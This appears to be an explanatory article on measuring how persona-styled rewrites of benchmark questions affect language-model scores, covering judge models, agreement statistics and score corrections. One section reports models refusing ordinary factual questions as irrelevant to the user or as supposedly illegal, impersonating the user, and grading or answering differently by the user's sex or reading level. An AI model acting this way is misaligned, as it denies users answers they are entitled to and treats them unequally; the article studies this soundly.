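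A request for a LEGO story is harder to judge. The seed question asked for a short adventure in which a LEGO squirrel helps a lost duck find its way home through the woods. The story had to have exactly three paragraphs, separated by a divider of three asterisks, and could not contain the word "depression". The persona was a senior lecturer in Welsh and media studies. The rewriter kept the plot and all three constraints, but added an instruction to leave out fluff, a comparison with "a good Welsh-language haiku" and a remark about editing students' A-level essays. The judge again chose "added content" all three times.

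A program that checked only the three constraints would mark answers to both versions the same way, so the rewrite meets the same-answer standard for a benchmark scored like that. It fails the same-request standard only slightly, because the seed question already asked for a short story. The haiku comparison is a bigger risk, because a model that took it literally could write in Welsh, or produce three lines instead of three paragraphs, and lose a point it would have earned on the original.

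In another example, the rewording didn't change the request. The user wants the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" repeated twice, with exactly six asterisks in between and no other text. PersonaFactory is supposed to skip exact-format tasks, but it rewrote this one for a 24-year-old Ukrainian student who types in lowercase. The rewriter used "u", "pls" and "ty" and removed most of the punctuation. It kept the sentence, the number of repetitions and the asterisks, and nothing in the message reveals that the user is Ukrainian or a student. All three labels were "same request".

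Even this rewrite may be harder than the original. The student shortens "don't" to "dn", so the last instruction becomes "dn add any other text or explanation". A reader who skips this unusual abbreviation would read an instruction to add text.

The judge was less consistent about jokes. A rewrite for a recruiter at a financial technology company describes a pie as a "fintech" version of a grandmother's recipe, with performance indicators for flavour. In three checks, the judge labelled this rewrite "same request" twice and "added content" once. In another rewrite, it accepted all three times a sarcastic aside about parks that an education bureaucrat might have approved. Neither joke adds a request, but a model might still respond to it.

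### Where style ends and content begins

One way to decide whether a feature of a reworded question is style or content is to imagine a reader who knows the style well. The feature is style if that reader would accept the same answers to both wordings, even if other readers find it confusing, and content if the acceptable answers differ.

Hedging can change a question or leave it the same, depending on what the doubt is about. "I was just wondering if you could maybe tell me how long the train takes" only makes the request more timid, so the answer is still 155 minutes. "I think it leaves at 14:10" casts doubt on a fact that the answer depends on, so advice to check the timetable might be a reasonable response. The difference matters because Truong and colleagues found more hedging in the rewrites of their worst-performing personas, and a count of words such as "maybe" and "think" doesn't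 show whether the doubt concerns the request or the facts.

Polite rewording can make a constraint ambiguous. "Could you write three paragraphs, please?" is still a firm request, but "Three paragraphs would be lovely, if it's not too much bother" could be an instruction or a preference. A model that writes four paragraphs in response to the second wording has arguably done nothing wrong, but a program that counts paragraphs would still fail it.

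Making a question vaguer nearly always changes what it asks when the missing detail affects the answer. Replacing a date with "a while back" is harmless unless the answer depends on the month. But real users are often vague, so a tester who removes every vague rewrite also removes a common feature of ordinary messages. A tester who keeps them needs a new marking rule, because the best response may be to ask for the missing detail. The test then measures whether the model notices that it lacks information, instead of what the original question tested.

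Most spelling mistakes are harmless because they don't produce a real word, and readers can see what the writer meant. Mistakes that produce a different real word are riskier. If someone asks whether there is a "casual link" between smoking and cancer, the context shows that they mean "causal". In a question about two friends, the context might not show which word they meant. In a programming problem such as those in DS-1000, a misspelled column name changes the problem even when the mistake is obvious, because code that uses the wrong name will not run.

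Dialect grammar is different because the writer has made no mistake. In Irish English, "I'm after taking two tablets" means the speaker has just taken them, but a reader who knows only standard English might think she wants two tablets. If she then asks when she can take another, the two readings call for very different replies. In African American English, "she be working at the bank" means she usually works there, but an outsider might think she is there now. Because a rule of the dialect settles the meaning in both cases, these features count as style, and a model that misreads them has made an error.

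This reasoning holds only if the rewriter uses the dialect correctly. If it writes "she be working" for a woman who is at the bank right now, it changes the facts for the readers who know the dialect best. Only someone who knows the dialect can tell whether the tested model misinterpreted a correct sentence or correctly interpreted an incorrect one. A judge model that applies only the standard meaning will reject good rewrites and accept bad ones.

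### When a rewrite reveals the user

A model may respond to facts about the user as well as to the wording. If a rewriter restyles a question and also adds "I'm a nurse", a wrong answer could be due to either change.

Details about the user change the correct answer to some questions. If a user asks whether a medicine is safe and adds that she is pregnant, the answer is different, so that detail is part of the question. The user's identity should not change the answer to other questions, such as which country's parliament is called the Vouli.

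In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They took five benchmarks of factual questions and used two automatic classifiers to remove any questions that might be subjective. They then put a short description of the user before each remaining question, leaving the question's wording unchanged. Some descriptions fitted the topic, such as a trainee chronobiologist asking about a pioneer of the field, while others were chosen at random from PersonaHub. The main comparison covered six models, each instructed to be an objective question-answering assistant.

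The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3 and the newer Sonnet 3.5. PubMedQA has biomedical research questions, TriviaQA general knowledge questions, and GPQA difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Model | No description | User fits the topic | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| PubMedQA | Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
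| TriviaQA | Sonnet 3 | 87.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| GPQA | Sonnet 3 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| GPQA | Sonnet 3.5 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

On PubMedQA, all six models did significantly worse with a random user. On GPQA, none of the differences was significant. On TriviaQA, Sonnet 3 fell by almost 28 percentage points, but none of the other five lost more than 1.3.

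Many of the errors were refusals. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a model was right with one version of the prompt and wrong with the other. In 868 of them, the model replied that it didn't know the answer, though it had answered correctly without the user description. In 206, it declined to answer because it treated the question as irrelevant to the user. When a professional swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, a model replied that the question had nothing to do with swimming. When a safecracker asked about the Vouli, a model refused to help with illegal activities. In 35 cases, the model took on the user's identity, as when an orthodontist asked about a European river and the model replied that its own training was in dentistry.

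The objectivity instruction reduced the problem but did not solve it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Sonnet 3 with a random user lost about 89% of its original accuracy without the instruction and 58% with it. The user's attitude also mattered. Sonnet 3.5 scored 31.5% on SimpleQA with no description and 31.4% with a random user, but 16.0% when the user was sceptical and 14.5% when the user was credulous. These models are now old, and the more capable ones in the study generally varied less, so current models may react less strongly.

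The effect also depends on the task. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assigned a sex, ethnicity or migrant status to four models and gave them multiple-choice questions. Only two of 720 comparisons between these roles remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they instead attributed the characteristic to the user and asked what salary to request in a job interview, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant. In another experiment, the models graded a user's answer to a multiple-choice question. Wherever the user's sex made a significant difference, the models accepted the woman's answer more often than the man's, even when it was wrong.

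A tester can separate the effect of disclosing a personal fact from the effect of writing style by using four versions of each question: the original, the original with the fact added, the rewrite without the fact, and the rewrite with it. If accuracy falls only when the fact is present, the style did not cause the drop.

But style can also reveal the user. One of Doan and colleagues' rewrites turned a question in standard German into Bernese dialect. The judge model found the request unchanged, yet the spelling alone suggests where the writer comes from. A disclosure rule that banned all hints would therefore rule out dialect. A realistic rule would ban stated facts about the user and accept that the evaluated model may still infer things about them from the writing.

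A model's inferences about the user could affect its score even when it interprets every word correctly. On identical PubMedQA questions, Sonnet 3 got 40.8% right when Akpinar and colleagues described the user as having an advanced reading level and 31.0% when they described a basic one. They report that the Sonnet models often gave users with a basic reading level wrong answers or redirected them to simpler material. A model may respond in the same way if it infers from "'cause" and "gonna" that the user has little schooling.

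## How rewrites are checked for changed meaning

Truong and colleagues used 500 passages from CoQA, so rewriting each one for 1,200 personas produces up to 600,000 new passages. That is too many for people to read, so researchers check for changed meaning automatically and read only a small sample themselves.

A check can accept a faulty rewrite (a false positive) or reject a sound one (a false negative). False positives do more damage, because the evaluated model loses points on questions that the text no longer answers. False negatives waste data, and they distort the result if the rejected rewrites were unusually hard or easy.

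### Whether the answer still follows

Truong and colleagues rely mainly on an entailment check, in which the judge model decides whether the correct answer follows from the rewritten passage. This catches the most serious fault, which is losing a fact the question depends on, such as the month Lucy's neighbours bought their house.

The judge also can't detect what the rewriter added or softened, because it never receives the original passage. It checks only whether the correct answer seems to follow, so a rewrite that makes a second answer equally plausible may still pass. The judge's task is also easier than the evaluated model's, because confirming a given answer, such as "thank you", takes less understanding than finding it.

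Entailment suits some benchmarks better than others. CoQA answers mostly come straight from the passage. In CosmosQA, the correct option is often a sensible inference about people's motives that the passage may only suggest. In DS-1000, the answer is a Python program, and many programs can solve the same problem, so it is unclear what it means for one to follow from the description. Truong and colleagues published a single prompt for the check and measured its accuracy only on CoQA.

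### A test with 77 wrong answers

To choose their judges, Truong and colleagues altered 77 correct CoQA answers by hand to make them wrong, then counted how often each candidate model accepted one. Some alterations added "not" or turned a yes into a no. Others reversed a whole statement, changed a number, place or action, or swapped names or dates between two answers about the same passage. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

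| Judge model | Wrong answers accepted | Approximate count out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3% | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4% | 3 |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 35% | 27 |

No model rejected a correct answer. Truong and colleagues chose Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Four models they didn't choose made fewer errors than Gemma, but they presumably accepted this because the chosen models also had to rewrite the questions.

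Qwen wrongly accepted none of the 77 altered answers, but its true error rate could still be nearly 4%. A judge that wrongly accepts 3.8% of altered answers would have a 5% chance of making no errors on 77 of them. Gemma wrongly accepted ten of the 77, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 22% for its error rate.

A bigger problem is that the test altered answers, while rewriters alter passages. A wrong answer usually contradicts the passage. But a rewriter may leave out information, so that the passage neither supports nor contradicts the answer, and a judge can fill that gap from general knowledge. None of the test's alterations imitates such an omission. The test also appears to have used the original passages. If so, it did not measure whether the judges could understand slang or unusual grammar.

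The judges' behaviour on real rewrites suggests that the test was too easy. Qwen and Gemma disagreed on about 15% of these rewrites. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their error rates on real rewrites must add up to at least about 15%. In the test, their error rates added up to only 13% on wrong answers and zero on correct ones.

Gemma was also the more lenient of the two in the test, but it was the more conservative on the rewrites, so Truong and colleagues based their main results on it. The comparison is rough, because the 15% may be a share of whole passages, while the test's error rates are for single answers. But it gives little reason to trust that those error rates apply to rewrites.

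### Rejected questions in an accepted passage

The main results include every rewritten passage for which the judge accepted at least 75% of the questions. A CoQA passage with 20 questions can therefore stay in the test even if the judge considered five of them unanswerable. The other benchmarks have fewer questions per item (one to four in CosmosQA, one or two in DS-1000), so a single rejection removes the item unless it has exactly four questions.

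Truong and colleagues also tried removing each rejected question individually and found no meaningful difference in the results. They give no figures, but this finding largely answers the objection to the 75% rule. It doesn't address unanswerable questions that the judge wrongly accepted, because those stay in the test under either rule.

### Is the measured drop a lower bound?

Truong and colleagues argue that, because of their filtering, the measured loss of accuracy underestimates the effect of style. A strict judge discards some sound rewrites along with the faulty ones. If those sound ones are the hardest to understand, discarding them makes the test easier and the measured loss smaller.

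The valid rewrites that the judge wrongly discards are plausibly harder than average, since wording that confuses the judge may well confuse another language model. But their removal makes the measured drop in score too small only if few faulty rewrites remain. Each faulty rewrite can lower the score for a reason unrelated to style, which makes the measured drop too large.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 rewrites are faulty and the judge wrongly accepts 13% of the faulty ones. The test then consists of 800 sound rewrites and 26 faulty ones, so about 3% of it is faulty. A model that would have answered all the original questions correctly could lose about 3 points. If the judge wrongly accepted only 4% of the faulty rewrites, the model could lose about 1 point.

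Comparing persona rewrites with baseline rewrites in standard English partly solves this problem, because baseline rewrites can lose information too. If both sets have the same share of faults, the faults roughly cancel out when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. But a persona gives the rewriter more reasons to change the text, so persona rewrites probably contain more faults.

To support their claim, Truong and colleagues put a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the disputed 15% of rewrites back into the test. They repeated this ten times with the rewrites reshuffled, and used the highest and lowest scores as error bars. Adding disputed rewrites lowered scores about 88% of the time, by about 4 percentage points. When scores rose, they rose by about 2 points.

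Models may score lower on the rewrites the filter removed because those rewrites were harder but kept the question's meaning, or because they had lost information needed to answer. To find out which, someone would have to read a sample of the removed rewrites, separate those that kept the meaning from those that didn't, and score the models on each group. If accuracy is low even on the rewrites that kept the meaning, the filter has hidden part of the effect of style. If it is low only on the others, removing them was justified.

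The error bars also don't account for rewrites on which both judges made the same mistake. Such mistakes are a real possibility because the two judges also wrote the rewrites.

Truong and colleagues also compared the writing before and after filtering. The vocabulary was about equally varied, so the filter does not seem to have singled out unusual wording. The rejected rewrites differed in length and, for the worst-performing personas, in how much they hedged. The judge may have mistaken hedged facts for missing ones and so removed sound rewrites in a difficult style, as the lower-bound argument requires. But it may also have been right to reject them, because the hedges could have cast doubt on facts that the original stated plainly.

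The choice of filter affects the ranking of personas less than it affects the measured drop. Largely the same personas did worst regardless of which judge filtered the rewrites or how many disputed rewrites were restored. Their rewrites could still contain more faults than those of other personas. Unless people read the disputed rewrites, the measured drop is best treated as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

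### A lenient verdict and a strict one

A judge that compares the rewrite with the seed question can catch additions and changed requests that an entailment check misses. Doan and colleagues made this comparison in two ways, both with MiniMax-M2.5 as the judge, and got very different results.

Their lenient check is pass or fail. The judge decides whether the rewrite still asks for the same thing in the same language, without new tasks or invented content, and 96.6% of messages pass. For the strict check, the judge chooses one of four labels without seeing the persona. These are the results for about 2.37 million messages:

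| Strict label | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Same request | 74.0% |
| Added content | 18.5% |
| Dropped content | 4.1% |
| Scope change | 3.5% |

The lenient check passed 91.5% of the messages that the strict label flagged, and nearly a quarter of all messages pass one check and fail the other. The lenient check's rules also forbid invented content, but the judge seems to miss small additions when asked for an overall verdict and to flag them when "added content" is one of the options.

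Most flagged messages still made the same main request. The judge passed 97.2% of messages when it checked only whether they kept that main request. That may be good enough for training data, and Doan and colleagues found that training only on conversations with no flagged messages did not change their results.

The strict label matters more for a benchmark, because one added condition can change the correct answer. But many additions don't change it, so a tester who discards every flagged rewrite loses usable items. Flagged rewrites that pass an entailment check are good candidates for human review.

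Doan and colleagues checked MiniMax's strict labels by having a second judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, label 4,903 messages. The two sets of labels agreed moderately well. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 messages without knowing the persona, the rewriter or MiniMax's label. MiniMax's labels agreed with one researcher's about as well as the two researchers' labels agreed with each other, and less well with the other researcher's. In nine cases, the researchers gave the same label and MiniMax gave a different one, which was stricter in eight of the nine. The strict label therefore seems to overstate drift slightly, if anything.

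However, the 97.2% for the core request may be too high. Both readers found the core request intact in only 92 of their 100 messages, although that sample is small. Some of the apparent drift came from the seed questions, which were unclear for five of the 34 messages that one reader marked as changed. One seed question read only "Prepositions of place", and a rewriter has to guess what the user wants to turn that into a natural message.

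The choice of rewriter strongly affects how often content is added. On 800 prompts, Gemma 4 31B added content to none of the messages when it had no persona and to 1.5% when it had only the persona's background. Ministral 3 14B added content to 8.9% of messages even without a persona. A tester who finds many additions should therefore try another rewriter before changing the personas.

### Four judges and the same 100 rewrites

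The share of rewrites judged to have changed the meaning also depends on which model is the judge. Doan and colleagues asked four models whether each of 100 rewrites kept the original intent. Gemma 4 31B and MiniMax-M2.5 each passed 68% of the rewrites, GLM-4.7-Flash passed 83%, and Ministral 3 14B passed 93%.

To find out whether two judges accept the same rewrites, we can count how often they agree. But two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

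kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MiniMax and Ministral gave the same verdict on 73 of the 100 rewrites. MiniMax passed 68% of the rewrites and Ministral passed 93%, so by chance both would pass about 63% and both would fail about 2%, for a total agreement of about 65.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655), or 0.22. MiniMax and Gemma agreed on 94 rewrites, with 56.5% agreement expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.86. The other pairs had values from 0.22 to 0.55.

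Kappa becomes hard to interpret when nearly every item passes. When the same four models judged whether the rewrites showed the persona's style, GLM and Ministral agreed on 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.06. Both passed at least 92% of the rewrites, which left few rejections to agree on.

The same arithmetic applies to the 85% agreement between Qwen and Gemma in the study by Truong and colleagues. If each judge accepted half of the rewrites, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, which is fairly good. If each accepted 90%, kappa is 0.17. The paper doesn't report the acceptance rates, so readers can't tell which value is closer to the actual kappa.

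Ministral was the most lenient judge of whether rewrites kept their original meaning, and it was also the least faithful rewriter. In an experiment with single-trait personas, its rewrites kept the intent only about 38% of the time, compared with 77% for both Gemma and MiniMax. A model that changes meaning when it rewrites may also miss such changes when it judges, but one model is weak evidence for this.

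### What a similarity score measures

Measuring embedding similarity takes less compute than running a judge model. An embedding model turns the original question and its rewrite into lists of numbers, and a program computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. A tester can do this for millions of rewrites, but a low score may mean either that the style changed or that content was lost.

*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) used similarity scores to catch bad rewrites of 1,954 commonsense questions. When a rewrite scored low, the rewriter tried again with the score added to its prompt. Even with three new attempts, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every age and gender group and for both evaluated models. Either the new versions were no more faithful to the original questions, or few of the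 errors had come from lost meaning.

Arora and colleagues also found that, on average, questions answered incorrectly had rewrites that were less similar to the originals than questions answered correctly. Rewrites that lost facts would produce this pattern, but so would rewrites that kept every fact and confused the model with slang.

Doan and colleagues found that the average similarity between rewrites and originals fell from 0.97 without a persona to 0.90 with their full profile. The rewrites both gained style and lost some meaning, so we can't tell from the score alone how much each change contributed to the drop.

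The average similarity of 0.66 between different rewrites of one item is ambiguous in the same way. Truong and colleagues take it as evidence that the rewrites vary in style but keep the same core information. However, they use cosine similarity elsewhere to score CoQA answers because it takes meaning into account, so a low value between rewrites could also reflect lost facts.

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a rewrite has kept the original meaning. For example, a question might give a train's departure time as 14:10 and its arrival time as 16:45, and ask how many minutes the journey takes. If the rewriter changes only 16:45 to 16:54, the text is almost identical, but the correct answer goes from 155 minutes to 164. The rewrite "train leaves 14:10 gets there 16:45, how many mins is that" looks much less like the original but has the same answer. An embedding model would probably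 rate the faulty version as more similar to the original.

Similarity is therefore more useful for choosing which rewrites to read than for deciding which to keep. A tester could measure it among rewrites that people have confirmed keep the original meaning. If those still average around 0.66, varied style can explain the low value. If they score much higher, lost content is the more likely explanation.

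### Numbers, code and quotations

Simple rules can catch changes to specific details, such as an arrival time. Doan and colleagues used pattern matching to compare the numbers, code and quoted text in each reworded message with those in the original. Numbers were unchanged in 98.9% of cases, quotations in 95.5%, and code and other technical identifiers in 90.4%. Masking had already prevented some losses.

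The software kept the original wording of 45,453 messages because the rewriter lost a masked item on every attempt. It left another 31,716 unchanged because the rewrite was much too short.

These rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they check only the characters. The number rule checks whether every number in the original also appears in the rewrite. It rejects "ten past two" as a replacement for 14:10, even though it means the same. It accepts a rewrite that swaps a train's 14:10 departure and 16:45 arrival, and it ignores any numbers the rewriter invented. A tester can add rules for words such as "not", "except" and "at least", but a rewriter can change a condition without changing any of those words.

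For DS-1000, a rule should check that every column and variable name in the original also appears in the rewrite, because a judge model could easily miss one altered letter in a column name. Truong and colleagues don't describe such a rule.

Plain substitutions of technical words are harder to catch with rules. *Mapping Personas to Text Transformations* (Sillano, De Russis and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting a persona rewrite into separate steps, so that a writer can see which persona trait caused each change. It sorts the changes into five types: vocabulary, sentence structure, content, style and tone. In the paper's example, GPT-5.4 simplifies a sentence on the second law of thermodynamics for a 16-year-old with no physics background. In the vocabulary step, "isolated system" becomes "closed system".

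In thermodynamics, an isolated system exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings, while a closed system can exchange energy. A sealed bottle of water in a fridge is a closed system, and its entropy falls as it cools, so the simplified sentence is no longer true. A later step restores precise terms but leaves this one unchanged, and Sillano and colleagues don't comment on it.

A log that labels each change by type would show a reviewer where to look for changed meaning, which is hard to tell when the rewriter changes everything at once. But the reviewer would have to check the vocabulary changes as well as those labelled as content.

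### What human readers find

People can catch all of these faults, but what they find depends on which rewrites they read. Truong and colleagues reviewed the 60 examples per benchmark where performance had changed most from the original. This is a good way to find serious faults, since a rewrite that loses a key fact is likely to cause a large drop. But these examples aren't typical, so reviewing them can't give an error rate for the whole set. The paper also doesn't report how many of them were faulty.

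Arora and colleagues read rewrites that a model had answered incorrectly. They counted a rewrite as invalid if it changed the original meaning or added information.

| Questions answered incorrectly | Changed meaning | Added information | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both the male and female versions | 15.3% | 9.7% | 75.0% |
| Only in the male version | 4.3% | 8.7% | 87.0% |
| Only in the female version | 3.6% | 32.1% | 64.3% |

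Between 13% and 36% of these errors therefore involved a faulty rewrite. In the female versions, the rewriter often added verbs of kindness or politeness, which can easily change the answer to a question about how someone felt or behaved. The rewriter was Llama 2, which is long out of date, so the rates probably don't apply to current models.

The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 72, 23 and 28 questions, so they are imprecise. Arora and colleagues report no similar check of the rewrites that the model answered correctly. Faults would explain little of the loss in accuracy if a quarter of those rewrites were also faulty, but a good deal of it if almost none were.

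In a study by Doan and colleagues, AI experts compared original messages with their rewrites and rated from 1 to 5 how well the meaning was preserved. The 89 ratings averaged 3.94, and 15.7% were 1 or 2. English, German and Ukrainian each averaged at least 4.6, while Greek averaged 2.3. Most languages had only one rater, so the differences may partly reflect how strict each rater was. But the low Greek scores came mainly from a few items with faults such as garbled text, and an average over all languages would hide those faults.

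Readers who see the original first can easily miss an ambiguity, because they already know what the question is supposed to mean. It is better to give them only the rewrite and ask them to answer it, as the evaluated model must. If they can't answer, or their answer differs from the key, they can then compare the two versions to find out why. For dialect rewrites, the readers must know the dialect.

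### Checking in order of cost

A tester can run the cheap checks on every rewrite and keep the expensive ones for a sample.

1. **Rules.** Compare numbers, units, names, code, quotations and negations with the original, and reject rewrites that are suspiciously short. Send doubtful cases, such as a time written in words, to a judge instead of discarding them.

2. **Similarity.** Compute it for all rewrites, including the baseline rewrites in standard English. Use unusually low scores to choose extra items for human reading, and don't reject a rewrite on this score alone.

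3. **Judge models.** Use an entailment check for each question and a strict comparison with the seed question. The judges should come from different model families and should not be the rewriter or an evaluated model. Remove rejected questions individually, and report results with and without the items on which the judges disagree.

4. **Planted faults.** Test the judges on sound persona rewrites in which someone has deliberately removed a fact, added a condition or swapped two numbers. If a judge catches all of 77 planted faults, it could still miss nearly 4% of similar ones. If it catches all of 300, the limit is about 1%.

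5. **A blind human sample.** Draw rewrites at random from those that passed and those that failed, and mix in baseline rewrites and original questions. Readers should not know which is which, or what the judges decided. The originals show how many seed questions were ambiguous from the start, and the baseline rewrites show how many faults come from rewriting in general.

The number of rewrites that people check should depend on the size of the accuracy change being studied. If readers find five faults in 100 accepted rewrites, the true fault rate is probably between 2% and 11%, so faulty rewrites could account for all of a 3-point drop in accuracy. If they find none in 300, the rate is probably below 1%, and faults could account for at most about 1 point of the drop.

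## What persona rewrites do to benchmark scores

Truong and colleagues compared persona rewrites with baseline rewrites in standard American English. Averaged over all 1,200 personas, scores were lower on the persona rewrites for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. All ten models have openly available weights and date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. They range in size from the very small Gemma 3 1B to Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It is fairly clear that scores are lower on persona rewrites, but much less clear by how much or why.

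### Three versions of each item

Each model answered the original item, a baseline rewrite and the persona rewrites. The style effect is the difference between the two kinds of rewrite:

style effect = persona score − baseline score

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original questions, 76% on the baseline rewrites and 70% on the persona rewrites (these numbers are invented). Its score drops ten points in total, but rewriting alone accounts for four of them, so the style effect is −6 points. A tester without a baseline would attribute all ten points to the persona.

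The paper doesn't give a separate prompt for the baseline, but one of the 100 base personas is "A person that is well-versed in standard American English", so the baseline probably came from the usual prompt with that persona in it. If so, the baseline rewrites differ from the others only in the persona, as they should.

The score for CosmosQA and DS-1000 is accuracy. For CoQA, whose answers are short phrases, the comparisons between personas use the cosine similarity between the model's answer and the answer key.

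### When the hard questions drop out

The check for changed meaning rejects more rewrites of some questions than of others. If it mostly rejects rewrites of hard questions, the remaining test is easier than the original, and a model's score can rise even if it does worse on the remaining questions than on their original versions.

In an invented example with 100 questions, half easy and half hard, all the baseline rewrites pass the check, but only 50 of the persona rewrites do.

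| Group | Questions | Baseline accuracy | Persona rewrites that pass | Persona accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 90% | 40 | 80% |
| Hard | 50 | 40% | 10 | 30% |

The model scores ten points lower on the persona rewrites in both groups, but its raw score on them is 35 out of 50, or 70%, compared with 65% for the baseline. The style seems to help only because four out of five remaining questions are easy, which raises the raw score. To correct this, we give each group the weight it had in the original benchmark: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The style effect is then −10 points, which matches the drop within each group.

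Truong and colleagues do the same with ten groups. They average the ten models' scores on each original item, then sort the items by that average using k-means clustering, a procedure that puts similar values together. The general formula is

corrected score = sum over groups of (group's share of the original benchmark × score on its accepted rewrites)

This correction, called post-stratification, adjusts only for differences between groups. If the questions kept within a group are easier than the rejected ones, the corrected score is still too high.

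When the researchers average over several personas, they weight each by the number of its rewrites that passed the check. (The printed formula divides by the number of original items, so the weights don't add up to 1, which is presumably a slip.) This keeps a persona with few usable rewrites from distorting the average. But a style that is hard for the judge model may also be hard for the evaluated models. If so, the hardest styles count least, and the average loss looks too small.

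### Twenty per cent is not twenty points

Truong and colleagues' headline numbers are the gaps between the best- and worst-performing quarters of personas: 20 percentage points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000. A reader would naturally take the last figure to mean that accuracy falls from, say, 60% to 32%.

But the chart they cite shows relative change, the gain or loss as a percentage of the model's baseline score. Suppose a model's baseline accuracy is 20%, and its score drops by 2% of that baseline with the best personas and by 30% with the worst. The relative changes differ by 28 percentage points, but the accuracies, 19.6% and 14%, differ by only 5.6 points.

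The paper also gives absolute scores for one model, Qwen 3 32B. The text is not fully explicit about what the two scores are, but they appear to be for the best and worst quarters. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best quarter | Worst quarter | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Cosine similarity | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 14% |
| CosmosQA | Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 6% |
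| DS-1000 | Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 33% |

Qwen could not have lost 28 points of accuracy on DS-1000, because it had only 18 to lose.

Even when read as relative changes, the published numbers are inconsistent. The main text gives 20, 11 and 28 as averages, while an appendix gives the largest falls as 23%, 11% and 38%. On CosmosQA, the average and largest falls could both be 11% only if every model lost about that much, but Qwen lost about 6%. The 11 is therefore more likely to be the largest fall than the average.

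Truong and colleagues' suggestion that harder tasks are more sensitive to style depends on the choice of measure. They base it on relative spread, which was widest on DS-1000 and narrowest on CosmosQA, but a model with a low score loses a larger percentage of it for the same number of wrong answers. In percentage points, Qwen lost almost as much accuracy on CosmosQA (5) as on DS-1000 (6). Three benchmarks are also too few to establish such a pattern.

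Accuracy scores can hide or exaggerate the effects of rewording. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that restyling claims without a persona left accuracy stable but shifted the probabilities that models assigned. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the shifts seldom changed the verdict.

The CoQA scores are hard to interpret for another reason. A cosine similarity of 0.14 is very low for a model that usually finds the right fact. The model may be answering in full sentences while the answer key contains only a word or two. If so, a rewrite could lower the score by changing how the model phrases a correct answer.

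### Fourteen personas at the bottom

Truong and colleagues found 14 personas that were in the worst quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. In the published list, eight of these have the attribute "less than high school-educated", five are elderly and one is a native English speaker, although the paper's text gives the first two numbers as nine and four. The 14 include a restaurateur who wants graffiti removed, a museum educator who offers wine and art pairing workshops, and a radical who avoids Friday-night social events. One base persona, a small-town person who likes meat and potato stew, appears twice, once as elderly and once as a native English speaker.

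The personas' attributes clearly matter. Eight of these 14 personas have less than a high school education, but only one in 12 personas overall does, so a random 14 would include about one. Across models and tasks, this attribute was associated with relative score losses of up to 25%.

The paper's other argument for the importance of attributes is weaker. With Llama 3 8B on CosmosQA, adding different attributes to a single base persona made accuracy vary by up to 0.12, while accuracy varied by only 0.09 across the 100 base personas. But the 0.12 is the largest of 100 such ranges, and the largest of many ranges tends to be wide even if the differences are random.

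Another test with 500 base personas and no attributes gave smaller differences for every model. Several of the worst personas in that test were sceptical of technology or some other aspect of modern life. The best ones did about as well as the best personas with attributes, so adding attributes mostly made the bad results worse.

Larger and newer models also did badly with these personas. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the study, did badly with nearly all of the 14. Gemma 3 27B did badly with 12, even though it had helped to write and check the rewrites.

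### A leaderboard on which only one model moves

Leaderboards rank models by their benchmark scores, and the gaps between neighbours are often tiny. Truong and colleagues simulated how each of their models' ranks on the public DS-1000 leaderboard would change if that model answered persona rewrites. Depending on the personas, a model fell by as many as 19 places or rose by as many as 14. They say a shift of five percentage points in score could move a model by up to 16 places.

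A footnote says the simulation assumes that the other models' scores stay the same when one model's score changes. Take a hypothetical example in which model A scores 40% on the original questions and model B scores 38%. On rewrites for a difficult persona, A falls to 34% and B to 32%. A is still ahead, but the simulation would rank B first because it compares A's 34% with B's original 38%.

Other models' scores would probably fall too, since the personas that hurt one model's score on DS-1000 tended to hurt others' scores. When the researchers compared ten models on the same rewrites, most moved only one or two places in the ranking, and a few moved three or four. They point out that these models differ a lot in ability, so their ranking should be unusually stable. That is reasonable, and closely matched models could well change places more often, but a tester would have to give the rewrites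 to all of them to find out how often.

### How much of the gap is luck?

Even if personas had no effect, their scores would differ slightly, because the models choose their words partly at random and any new wording happens to suit some questions better than others. Sorting the personas by score would then put the best quarter ahead of the worst by chance alone. If these chance differences were normally distributed, the best quarter would average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the worst quarter 1.27 below it, a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations.

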